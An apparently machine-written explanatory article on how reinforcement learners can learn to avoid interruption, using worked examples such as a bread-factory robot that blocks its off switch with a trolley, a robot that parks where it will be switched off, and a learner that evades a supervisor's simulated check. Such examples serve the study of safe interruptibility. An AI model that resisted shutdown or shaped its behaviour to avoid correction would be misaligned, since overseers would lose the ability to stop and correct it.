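# Shutdown as a learned outcome: how a reinforcement learner that is interrupted can come to avoid interruption

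## Reward, value and what an interruption looks like to a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward, a number that the designers attach to what happens. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The people who supervise such a program sometimes have to stop it or take over its controls. In this report, an interruption is any outside intervention that stops the program or makes it act differently than it would have. If the program keeps learning while it is being interrupted, the interruptions become part of the experience it learns from, and it may come to act so that fewer of them occur. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, call this the big red button problem, after the emergency switch. The problem can arise even in a program with no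 concept of being switched off, because it only requires that the program's total reward be lower after an interruption.

### The vocabulary, on a lawn

Suppose a robot mower is learning to cut one garden. At each step, its *state* consists of its position, its battery charge and the patches where the grass is still long. It chooses an *action*, such as driving forward or turning left. The designers give it a *reward* of 1 for every square metre of long grass it cuts and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one run of the task, which here is one afternoon, from when the mower leaves its dock until a timer goes off at five o'clock.

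The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on. Designers usually make later reward count for less, by multiplying it by a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. With a discount of 0.9, cutting a square metre on each of the next three steps contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to the return. The *policy* is the rule by which the mower chooses an action in each state. The *value* of a state, or of an action taken in that state, is the expected return from it. Reward and value can easily differ. For example, turning round at the end of a row earns no reward but has a high value if a whole uncut row lies beyond it.

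The mower has to estimate these values. It also has to try actions that seem worse according to its current estimates, because otherwise it would never discover that an estimate was wrong. This is called *exploration*, and a common method is to take a random action occasionally. Exploration is also how a learner first finds an action that happens to prevent an interruption.

### How one step changes an estimate

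Many reinforcement learning methods correct an estimate slightly after each step:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (target − old estimate)

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate, a small fraction, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. In symbols, with V for the estimated value, s for the old state, s′ for the next one, r for the reward and α for the learning rate:

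$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose the mower has an estimate of 6 for the strip beside the flower bed. It cuts a square metre there, receives a reward of 1, and rolls on to open lawn, where its estimate is 8. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the strip rises from 6 to 6.22.

The mower did not wait until five o'clock to see what the afternoon really brought in. It used one estimate, the 8, to correct another, which is called *bootstrapping*. The corrections travel backwards in this way. The next time the mower comes to the flower bed from the patio, the new figure of 6.22 enters the target for the patio, and later the patio's figure enters the target for whatever came before that. A loss at one spot therefore ends up lowering the value of the choices that lead there. (A learner that stores values for actions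 also needs a forecast of its own next action. The two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, make that forecast differently, and a good deal about interruptions turns on it.)

### Three ways to record a stop

Now the owner steps in. The effect on learning depends on what the software writes down, and there are three main possibilities.

The simplest interruption is a *shutdown*, which ends the episode, so the learner earns nothing more in it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give the usual rule in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. At a true ending the target is the reward alone, and at every other step it is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. So if the owner presses stop just as the mower cuts its square metre by the flower bed, the target is 1 instead of 8.2, and the estimate drops from 6 to 5.5. If the owner does this on half of the mower's visits,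 the estimate will hover around 4.6, midway between the two targets. A strip along the fence with an estimate of 5 now looks better, even though the grass by the flower bed is as long as it was before.

Engineers sometimes want this effect. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took the wheel, so the learned value of a state estimated how far the car would travel before a takeover. The driver took over when the car had left its lane and could not recover, so the lost reward correctly penalised poor steering. Kendall and colleagues note that a car trained this way may choose to avoid harder manoeuvres.

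An interruption can also be recorded as a *forced action*. Suppose the owner uses a remote control to park the mower on the patio for ten minutes while the timer keeps running. The record then contains ten minutes of steps that the mower's policy did not choose, each with a reward of 0, and the afternoon's total is lower by the reward the mower would have earned by cutting grass in that time. What looks like a shutdown can also be recorded this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated warehouse in which the learner earns 50 for reaching a goal and −1 for every step. On the way it must cross a cell that interrupts it half of the time. The interruption holds the learner in place until the episode ends at 100 steps, and it still receives −1 for each step, so an interrupted run scores −100. A run that gets through scores 50 minus the number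 of steps taken.

Forced actions do not always lower the return, and in current robotics they often raise it. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained a robot arm to insert pegs and route cables while an operator stood ready to override it. The operator took over when failure or damage looked likely and let go once the arm was back in a recoverable position, so an attempt heading for failure could still end in success. The software stored the operator's steps along with the arm's own. If it had stored nothing else, a takeover might well have looked like something to count on. But the researchers also subtracted a penalty from the steps just before each takeover:

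$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1$$

Here λ is the size of the penalty, I is the number of earlier steps it applies to, and ρ, which is at most 1, shrinks it for steps further back. Only the first few takeovers in an episode carry the penalty, so that it does not outweigh the reward for the task. The penalty made training substantially more efficient. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two related methods in its review of earlier work. RLIF gives a negative reward when an intervention starts, and HIL-SERL stores the corrective steps both with its demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

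Engineers deliberately penalize interruptions in such systems because they want better work to reduce the number of takeovers. But the formula does not distinguish an arm that needs no correction from one that the operator cannot correct. This is presumably harmless for a machine that threads cables, since it has no action that would block the operator's controls, but it would matter for a machine that had one.

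The remaining possibility is a *pause*. A child runs across the lawn, the owner stops the mower, the timer stops with it, and a minute later both start again. If the software records no step for that minute, the entry after the pause directly follows the one before it. The target for the flower bed is still 8.2, and the return is the same as it would have been without the interruption. This holds only if the mower resumes where it stopped, with the same amount of time left. Riedl and Harrison note that an operator who steers a robot away from its work during an interruption can still reduce its reward, because the robot has to travel back before it can collect more.

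The same physical event can fall under more than one of these headings. Kendall and colleagues gave their safety driver an "undo" command for runs that ended through no fault of the car, for instance because another driver wanted to use the road. The command deleted the run and restored the model to its earlier state. A driver taking the wheel therefore counted against the car's behaviour in some runs and had no effect on learning in others. Pardo and colleagues show that the way a learner treats the end of an episode can greatly change what it learns, even when nobody intervenes. In a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, they cut every episode off after three steps. A learner that treated the cut-off as a true ending always headed for the nearer goal, while one that still added the value of the next state at the cut-off learned to head for the goal worth 50.

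### What the designer wants

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives an example of why interruptions should concern a designer even when the reward is sound. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go out and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. It rains half of the time. When it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside, and the robot earns nothing for the trip. On these figures alone, carrying averages 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The owner didn't intend the rescues as a judgment on carrying boxes, but they have changed the task the robot is learning.

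The designer therefore wants a learner that will "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", as Leike and colleagues put it. A learner can have reason to do either. If a shutdown counts as a return of 0, it is a loss to a learner that could have expected to get more than 0, and a gain to one that could have expected less, such as a mower that loses a point for every minute it runs and finds no grass to cut. The shutdown makes no difference only when the expected return is exactly 0. Orseau and Armstrong's standard is that, after any number of interruptions, the learner should act as if none would ever happen again.

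### Learned cost, survival drive and reasoned resistance

When a machine prevents its own shutdown, there are at least three possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

A reinforcement learner can learn from experience to avoid interruption. Riedl and Harrison describe how this might happen. An operator occasionally presses a button to stop a robot that is doing something dangerous. In one run, the robot happens to block access to the button while exploring. That run lasts longer and brings more reward, so the robot becomes more likely to do the same thing again. It doesn't need to know that the button exists. It could learn to lock a door in the same way, if runs with locked doors tended to last longer.

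A learner has to be interrupted to learn about a loss of this kind. Riedl and Harrison trained a learner in a small grid where it earned 10 points for each step in a target cell, lost 1 for each step anywhere else, and could go to the button and disable it. When nobody pressed the button during training, the learner walked straight to the target and stayed there, since disabling the button would only have wasted steps. In a second case, the button presses began after training ended. The learner's total fell from 9,967 to 5,655 and it still didn't disable the button, but this is weaker evidence because it was no longer learning.

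A survival drive, by contrast, would be a standing preference for continuing to run, regardless of how much reward the task gives. A learner with such a drive would have had a reason to disable the button in both cases. Reinforcement learning does not itself create this drive, but a designer can write one into the reward. Some standard simulated-robot tasks give a bonus at each step for staying alive, and Pardo and colleagues saw one learner settle for actively standing still and collecting it.

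Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest value. They prove that, for such an agent, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If all rewards are zero or above and some other action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If the rewards are all shifted down until they are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it, so it is hard to call the avoidance a drive to survive.

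That idealised agent works out in advance what it would lose by being stopped, so it does not learn its aversion from past stops either. This makes it a simple version of the remaining possibility, reasoned resistance. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes a fuller version, in which a system is intelligent enough to realise that it must keep operating to bring about the outcomes it is pursuing. Orseau and Armstrong trace the same worry to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Such a system could resist the first shutdown anyone ever attempted. Yudkowsky therefore objects to treating interruptibility as a general solution, because it changes only how a learner treats an interruption that has already happened.

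## The bread factory: how past reward puts a cost on being switched off

A learner that cannot foresee a shutdown can still learn to prevent one, if people have stopped it often enough. How often depends on how much reward it loses at each stop. In a constructed example, a robot cleans the floor of a bread factory for four hours a day and earns a reward of 1 for each hour of cleaning. On a fraction p of days, the supervisor needs the floor clear for a delivery and switches the robot off after the first hour, and it stays off until the next morning. The robot can instead spend the first hour pushing a loaded trolley in front of the switch. It earns nothing in that hour, but the supervisor can't reach the switch afterwards, so the robot cleans for the other three hours.

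Treat each day as one episode and leave out the discount. A robot that starts cleaning straight away earns 1 in the first hour and another 3 on the days when nobody switches it off, so its average return is

$$1 + 3(1-p) = 4 - 3p$$

Blocking the switch returns 3 every day, which equals the average return from simply cleaning when p = 1/3. The robot does better by simply cleaning if the supervisor stops it on fewer than a third of days, and by blocking if the supervisor stops it more often. At p = 1/2, for example, simply cleaning returns an average of 2.5 a day, compared with 3 for blocking.

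### Six days

Suppose the robot picks one of these two routines each morning and keeps a running average of the reward from each. Both averages start at 0, and the robot happens to begin with cleaning.

| Day | Routine | Return | Average for cleaning | Average for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 4 | 4 | 0 (untried) |
| 2 | clean | 1 | 2.5 | 0 (untried) |
| 3 | clean | 4 | 3 | 0 (untried) |
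| 4 | clean | 1 | 2.5 | 0 (untried) |
| 5 | block | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | block | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

The robot blocks the switch on the fifth morning only because it is exploring, and on the sixth because blocking has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. It will keep blocking the switch on every morning when it isn't exploring. Yudkowsky describes this kind of learning as repeating what worked well last time and avoiding what worked poorly. After six days the robot has stored two averages and a count of days for each. It has no concept of a supervisor, of death or of its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which analyses a robot that can reason about its switch, also attributes the incentive to the pursuit of an objective rather than to a built-in instinct.

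A learner that updates its estimates hour by hour, as the mower did, arrives at the same figures. It learns that the last three hours are worth 3. When the supervisor leaves it running, the target for the first hour of cleaning is therefore 1 + 3 = 4. When the supervisor switches it off, the episode ends and the target is 1. The targets differ by 3 because of a convention. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that the usual formula for the return treats the end of an episode as a state that the learner never leaves and where the reward is always 0. Programmers often assign that zero without deciding to. If the designers gave the robot a compensatory reward of 3 whenever the supervisor switched it off, the two targets would be the same.

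A few days' experience can also mislead the learner. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot on a quarter of days, so that cleaning is worth 3.25 on average. If a robot with accurate estimates and a learning rate of 0.1 is switched off twice in a row, its estimate for cleaning falls to 3.03 and then to 2.82, so it starts blocking the switch. It then learns about ordinary cleaning only when it explores. Two exploratory days without a switch-off would bring the estimate back above 3, but a robot that rarely explores might not have them for a long time.

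At p = 1/2, the robot that blocks its switch also cleans for longer, 3 hours a day instead of 2.5. A manager who looked only at hours cleaned would probably see the change as an improvement.

### What the result needs

The example generalises. Let L be the reward still to come at the moment of a stop, c the reward that the learner gives up in order to avoid stops, and q the fraction of stops that it thereby prevents. Avoidance then pays on average when

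$$p\,q\,L > c$$

In the factory L is 3, c is 1 and q is 1, which gives the threshold of 1/3.

L depends on when the stop comes. If the supervisor always waited until the end of the second hour, L would be only 2, and blocking would be worthwhile only if the stops came on more than half of days. If the supervisor waited until the end of the third hour, blocking would never be worthwhile, because the robot would give up an hour of cleaning to save at most one. Discounting also lowers L. With a discount of 0.9 per hour, the last three hours are worth about 2.44 when valued in the morning, and the threshold rises from 33% to 41%. With a discount of 0.5, they are worth 0.875, which is less than the hour the robot would give up, so it leaves the switch alone however often the supervisor uses it.

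The learner also needs an action that changes the chance of a stop. If the trolley only sometimes keeps the supervisor away from the switch, then at p = 1/2 it must succeed more than two thirds of the time for the robot to gain by using it. If no action changes the chance of a stop, the robot can't learn to avoid stops. Stops would still make later reward less likely, which works like a heavier discount, so the robot might come to favour jobs that give reward sooner.

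The robot can also learn to avoid being stopped without touching the switch. Suppose the supervisor stops it on half of all days because it splashes water near the ovens, and it could prevent this by cleaning more slowly, for a reward of 0.8 an hour. Four slow hours return 3.2, more than the 2.5 from accepting the stops or the 3 from blocking the switch, so the robot learns to clean slowly. If slow cleaning earned only 0.7 an hour, it would return 2.8, and the robot would learn to block the switch instead. The supervisor wanted the same thing in both cases, but the robot learned whichever way of avoiding the stops returned more reward.

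*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a remark that shows how much the cost of avoidance matters, made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others. Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell says that the optimal solution includes pressing the button if the chance of a switch-off is above zero, "however small". In the terms used here, c is 0, so any positive chance is enough. The bread robot tolerates occasional stops because it loses an hour's reward by using the trolley. Even the coffee robot would tolerate some if pressing the button delayed the coffee by one step and the discount were 0.9, since pressing would then be better only if the chance of a switch-off were above 10%. Russell's remark is also about the best solution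 to the task, which a learner may never find.

In most experiments, though, the learner has had to give up little reward to avoid interruption. In the simulated warehouse that Leike and colleagues built, the learner can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes its route to the goal longer. If the route takes 10 steps, for example, a learner that ignores the button scores 40 half of the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. Each extra step lowers the score by 1, so using the button improves the average as long as the detour adds fewer than 70 steps, and the whole grid is at most ten cells by ten. Of the two learners they trained on this task, one learned to use the button, while the other, which forecasts its own later actions differently, did not.

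Riedl and Harrison found the same behaviour when the button was pressed during training. A simulated operator walked around the grid, and each time it touched the button, the software moved the learner away from the target cell in a random direction. This happened about 50 times in a run of 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 runs, the learner came to make a detour to the button, disable it, and return to the target. It earned 9,945 points per run, only 22 fewer than a learner that nobody interrupted. The learner that had met no presses until after training earned 5,655, so it lost about 86 points per press. Preventing a single press would have saved almost four times as many points as the detour lost. These interruptions moved the learner instead of shutting it down, so L here is what it lost by being away from the target.

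A larger reward makes avoiding interruption more attractive unless avoidance also means giving up more reward. In the bread factory, avoidance both uses and saves hours of cleaning, so doubling the hourly reward doubles the loss and the gain, and the threshold stays at 1/3. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a response to an idea of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, analyses a case in which the gain can grow without the loss. A learner called the child earns a reward of its own and a separate reward for care, which it gets by serving requests. A supervisor called the mother interrupts the child's own reward, and the child can spend one step switching the mother off. In the paper's training world, the child does better by switching the mother off if the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times its own reward. In simulations in which its own reward was 6, the child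 frequently switched the mother off in all five runs of each "STOP" condition. In the conditions labelled as correction, the probability that it did so rounded to zero. To protect the mother, the reward for care would have to grow along with the child's own reward, which the paper treats as a limit of its method.

A learner finds out which behaviour earns more only by trying both. If the bread robot explores on one morning in ten, choosing between its two routines by coin toss, it will try blocking about once every twenty mornings. A real robot wouldn't have a ready-made routine for blocking the switch. If blocking took three particular moves in a row, each with a one-in-fifty chance, the robot would complete the sequence by chance about once in 125,000 attempts. Riedl and Harrison note that a learner takes substantially longer to discover the benefit of disabling the button when the button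 is farther from the target.

What the robot learns also depends on when it explores. A bread robot that tried the trolley during a month without deliveries would record 3 for blocking and 4 for cleaning, so it would have no reason to try blocking again soon. Relying on tests in which nobody touches the switch is therefore risky. They could show that a robot leaves the switch alone when it has never lost anything by doing so, but not what it would learn after a busy month.

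### When running costs reward

Designers often subtract a little reward at every step to make a learner hurry. Suppose the bread robot loses 1 for every hour it is running, whatever it does, and earns nothing for cleaning. A full day returns −4, and a day on which the supervisor switches it off after an hour returns −1. At p = 1/2, ordinary cleaning averages −2.5. Blocking the switch with the trolley would return −4 every day, so the robot has no incentive to do it.

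However, the robot may learn to get the supervisor to switch it off. Suppose it can park in the doorway that the bakers use, and the supervisor then always switches it off after the first hour, so that parking returns −1 every day. After four days of cleaning that return −4, −1, −4 and −1, and two days of parking, its averages are −2.5 for cleaning and −1 for parking. It learns to park in the doorway through the same update rule by which it learned to block the switch.

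Whether a switch-off is a loss or a gain depends on the sign of all the reward the robot can still expect, not only the hourly reward. If the designers added a bonus of 5 for finishing the floor by the end of the day, the robot, after its first hour, could expect −3 + 5 = 2 from staying on, and a switch-off would be a loss again. With a bonus of less than 3, it would still be a gain. In Leike and colleagues' warehouse, by contrast, an interruption doesn't stop the penalty for each step.

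Researchers have seen both effects in *adversarial imitation learning*, a method in which a learner is trained to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with D. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two faults that result from common reward formulas. In survival bias, the learner prolongs its episodes when the reward can never be negative, as with −log(1 − D). In termination bias, it ends them as soon as it can when the reward can never be positive, as with log D. The paper traces both faults to the implicit reward of 0 for the end of an episode.

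Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example of survival bias. The expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The learner gets a reward of 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the last, but about 0 for stepping back from the second state to the first, because the expert never does it. With a discount of 0.99, following the expert returns 0.77, while stepping back once and repeating the first move before finishing returns 1.06. The learner can therefore get more reward by circling than by going straight to the goal as the expert did. They describe termination bias with another reward formula, which can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy actions, most rewards are negative, and learners commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

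*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes two that distinguish the two faults. In both, the learner can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early, whatever the task, will do badly on the first and well on the second, so someone who ran only the second might conclude that it had learned the task.

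In this research, episodes end as part of the task, and no supervisor presses a switch. The research is therefore good evidence that the sign of the reward can make a learner prolong or cut short an episode, but weaker evidence that a learner would find a way to manipulate a person. Still, if a switch-off is recorded as the end of an episode, the update rule treats it like any other ending.

Some philosophers have proposed using the attraction to shutdown deliberately. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) suggests building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the system had completed tasks for them. The paper argues that shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and that such a system would have less reason to gather resources or protect itself. It also considers the danger that the system might manipulate people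 into shutting it down. The robot in the doorway, whose designers only wanted it to hurry, is a mild example of that danger.

### The warehouse robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot avoids interruptions without going near a switch. Shutdowns in the rain cut its average for carrying boxes in from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it earns for sorting them indoors. In the inequality above, L is 1 and c is 0.4, the difference between the two rewards, so the robot does better indoors once rain ends more than 40% of its trips. (This comparison is per trip. The diagram in Orseau and Armstrong also includes an unpaid step for going outside, and if one counts reward per step, sorting comes out ahead even in dry weather.)

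The change is gradual. Suppose the robot has worked only in dry weather and accurately estimates the value of a trip outside at 1. Then the rainy season begins, and every other trip ends in a shutdown, starting with the first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.9 after the first trip, rises to 0.91 after the second, and falls to 0.82 after the third. It drops below 0.6 on the thirteenth trip, with the seventh shutdown. From then on the robot sorts boxes, except when it explores. If an exploratory trip happens to be dry, the estimate rises to 0.63 and the robot starts going out again until the next shutdown. Over a long season it spends most of its time indoors and occasionally returns to carrying.

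An owner would find this harder to notice than a trolley in front of a switch, because sorting boxes is a job the designers gave the robot and rewarded. A penalty for tampering with the switch would not change this behaviour. The self-driving car would be a similar case if it came to avoid harder manoeuvres, as its developers warned it might.

The robot may not be making a mistake. If rain will always end half of its trips, then half of its trips bring in no boxes, and at these rewards sorting is the better use of its time. Orseau and Armstrong argue that the interruptions should still count as external to the task. Their argument is most convincing when the interruptions are temporary. If the owner bought the robot a waterproof cover so it never needed rescuing again, a robot that had learned nothing from the rescues would go straight back to carrying boxes. The one with an estimate of 0.59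 would keep sorting until it happened to explore, and it would stay indoors for good if the designers had already turned exploration off.

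## Why the learner's forecast of its own actions matters

In the six-day example, the bread robot picked a whole routine each morning, so it never had to forecast its own behaviour. A robot that chooses again every hour must make that forecast, because the value of an hour of cleaning depends on what the robot does next. Two learners with identical experience can reach different conclusions about whether to block the switch because they assume different next actions.

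The two standard algorithms both store an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and correct it after every step:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in the next state s′, whatever the learner goes on to do. Sarsa uses the estimate for a′, the action the learner actually takes there. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it can learn the value of the best policy while following another one. Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy it follows. Orseau and Armstrong explain that both normally arrive at the best policy if the learner keeps exploring but does so less and less, since its actual behaviour then approaches its best behaviour. Interruptions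 need not diminish in this way, so they can permanently prevent the two algorithms from reaching the same result.

### One shutdown, two forecasts

Suppose that after an hour of cleaning, the robot can either "carry on", which returns 3 over the rest of the day, or "stop", which returns 0 and ends the episode. The robot never picks "stop" itself, but on half of the days the supervisor switches it off, and the software records this as a forced "stop". If the robot spent the first hour moving the trolley instead, nobody can force it to stop, and it carries on for a return of 3.

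Assume that the robot already has accurate estimates for the second choice, 3 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. Four days of cleaning then give these targets for the first hour:

| Day | What the robot does after the first hour | Sarsa's target | Q-learning's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry on (its own choice) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 2 | stop (forced) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 3 | carry on (its own choice) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
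| 4 | stop (forced) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Both algorithms value blocking the switch at 3. Sarsa values cleaning at 2.5, the average of its targets, so its robot blocks the switch. Q-learning values cleaning at 4, so its robot leaves the switch alone. It would do so even if the supervisor stopped it on nine days out of ten, when cleaning would return an average of only 1.3 a day.

The harmless forecast is therefore the false one. The Q-learning robot expects 4 a day, gets 2.5, and could get 3 by using the trolley. More experience does not correct its forecast, because a forced stop changes only the estimate for stopping. The figure of 4 is correct for a hypothetical day in which the robot always takes its best action. The designer wants the robot to act on that figure, even though it does not describe what happens in the factory. The Sarsa robot blocks the switch because its forecast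 does account for what happens there. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses such problems with causal graphs, notes more generally that an agent that ignores what it knows about overrides usually gets less reward.

Q-learning's indifference also depends on easily overlooked programming choices, such as which action the software records. If it recorded the action the robot proposed instead of the one it carried out, the record for stopped days would show "carry on" followed by no reward. The estimate for carrying on would fall to 1.5, and Q-learning too would value cleaning at 2.5. Leike and colleagues ran into this problem in their simulated warehouse. The learner that ignored the button there, a neural-network version of Q-learning called Rainbow, did so only after they changed their program to record the executed move ("up") instead of the proposed one ("left").

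A common way to speed up learning has a similar effect. The learner adds up the real rewards from several steps, instead of just one, before switching to an estimate. With a two-step target, the bread robot would record 1 + 0 = 1 on a stopped day and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 on any other day, which again averages 2.5. Rainbow normally includes this feature, but Leike and colleagues turned it off because it makes the algorithm partly on-policy. Knowing that a learner uses "Q-learning" is therefore not enough to predict how interruption will affect it.

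### The same shutdown as an event in the world

Now suppose the software has no "stop" action. When the supervisor uses the switch, the record for the first hour ends with a new state, "off", in which every action is worth 0, so the highest estimate is also 0. Q-learning's target is therefore 1 on stopped days and 4 on the others. Its estimate for cleaning settles around 2.5, so it blocks the switch just as Sarsa does.

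Q-learning takes the maximum over the learner's own actions and the average over everything else that can happen. The result therefore depends on whether the shutdown counts as one of the learner's actions or as something that happens to it, even when nothing in the factory has changed. For Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot, which stays indoors because of the rain, the shutdown is something that happens to it, since their diagram shows it as one of the possible events outdoors.

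"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating interruptions as the learner's own actions. During an interruption, a second policy temporarily replaces the learner's, so that it looks as if the learner had "decided" to behave differently. The paper places this mechanism inside the agent. Pressing the button sends the agent a signal, and the agent's own software then hands control to the other policy. This is easy to arrange when an operator steers a robot by remote control, since the robot does carry out the operator's commands. It seems more artificial when somebody cuts the power, although a programmer can still record the action as "stop" afterwards.

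### Planners and policy gradients

A planner works out the values of actions from a model of its environment instead of storing an estimate for each one, but it also needs to forecast its own behaviour. The best-known idealised planner is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) contrasts it with a variant called Self-AIXI. AIXI weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment and searches all sequences of future actions for the best one. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions, using a mixture of policies that gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

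The two planners might act differently in the bread factory, though neither paper applies its agents to interruptions. Suppose both planners know the factory well, and the record lists forced stops among their own past actions. A planner that assumes it will always take its best action values cleaning at 4. One that predicts its behaviour from the record would expect to stop on half the days, so it would value cleaning at 2.5 and block the switch. Without interruptions, the difference should mostly disappear. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) finds that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions, but that a version with added exploration becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

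*Policy-gradient* methods can do without any forecast. They adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when a high return followed it and less likely, relative to the alternatives, when the return was low. If the bread robot blocks the switch with probability x, its average return is

$$3x + 2.5(1-x) = 2.5 + 0.5x$$

This rises with x, so the method gradually increases x until the robot blocks the switch nearly every day. Whether the shutdown is recorded as an action or as an event doesn't affect this choice, because the day's return is the same. A2C, the learner that used the button in Leike and colleagues' warehouse, is a policy-gradient method that also learns the value of its own behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made indifferent to interruptions.

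### Actions that somebody else can change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give these cases a common mathematical form. The usual model of a reinforcement learning task, a *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule P_S for how actions lead from state to state, a reward function R and a discount γ. They add one more rule, P_A, to obtain a *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process*:

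$$\widetilde{\mathcal M} = (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma)$$

P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a occurs in state s when the learner's policy is π. In an ordinary task, this equals the probability that the policy gives to a. In the bread factory at p = 1/2, the probability of "stop" after an hour of cleaning is at least 1/2, whatever the policy. P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as on the action chosen at that moment, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects a robot's program before letting it proceed.

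The paper distinguishes the *virtual* policy, which the learner chooses, from the *empirical* policy, which describes what actually happens. This exposes an ambiguity in Sarsa. Its next action could come from either policy, and in ordinary tasks nobody needs to ask which. Langlois and Everitt prove what each version learns in the long run, under conditions such as sufficient exploration:

| Algorithm | Next action used in the estimate | Effect of modified actions |
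|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the learner's own policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one carried out | avoids states where they will cost reward later, but ignores them in the current step |
| Evolution strategies | none: compares the total rewards of whole policies | avoids such states, and also shapes the policy so as not to trigger them |

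Sarsa in the bread factory was Empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version, and reaches the same result as Q-learning even though it is on-policy. How an algorithm responds to interruption depends on which next action enters the target. Leike and colleagues had explained their results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt show that this difference does not reliably predict the response.

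The last two rows of the table describe different ways of avoiding modification. A learner can change its situation, for example by blocking a switch or hiding from a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call the tendency to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. A learner can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in, or sees none. They call this tendency an *adversarial policy incentive*. They mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its bad actions.

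Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In one constructed example, the supervisor steps in only if the policy always picks a certain action. That action has the highest value as long as the policy sometimes picks something else, so the learner moves towards always picking it. Once the learner always does, the supervisor steps in and the action's value collapses.

### Three experiments

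Langlois and Everitt built a task with a flawed reward to distinguish the algorithms. The learner first chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then do the job honestly or exploit the flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before any real job, a supervisor simulates the learner's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor forces the learner to abort the real job, and the learner receives a reward of −3.

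All 100 training runs of a given algorithm, each ten million steps long, ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
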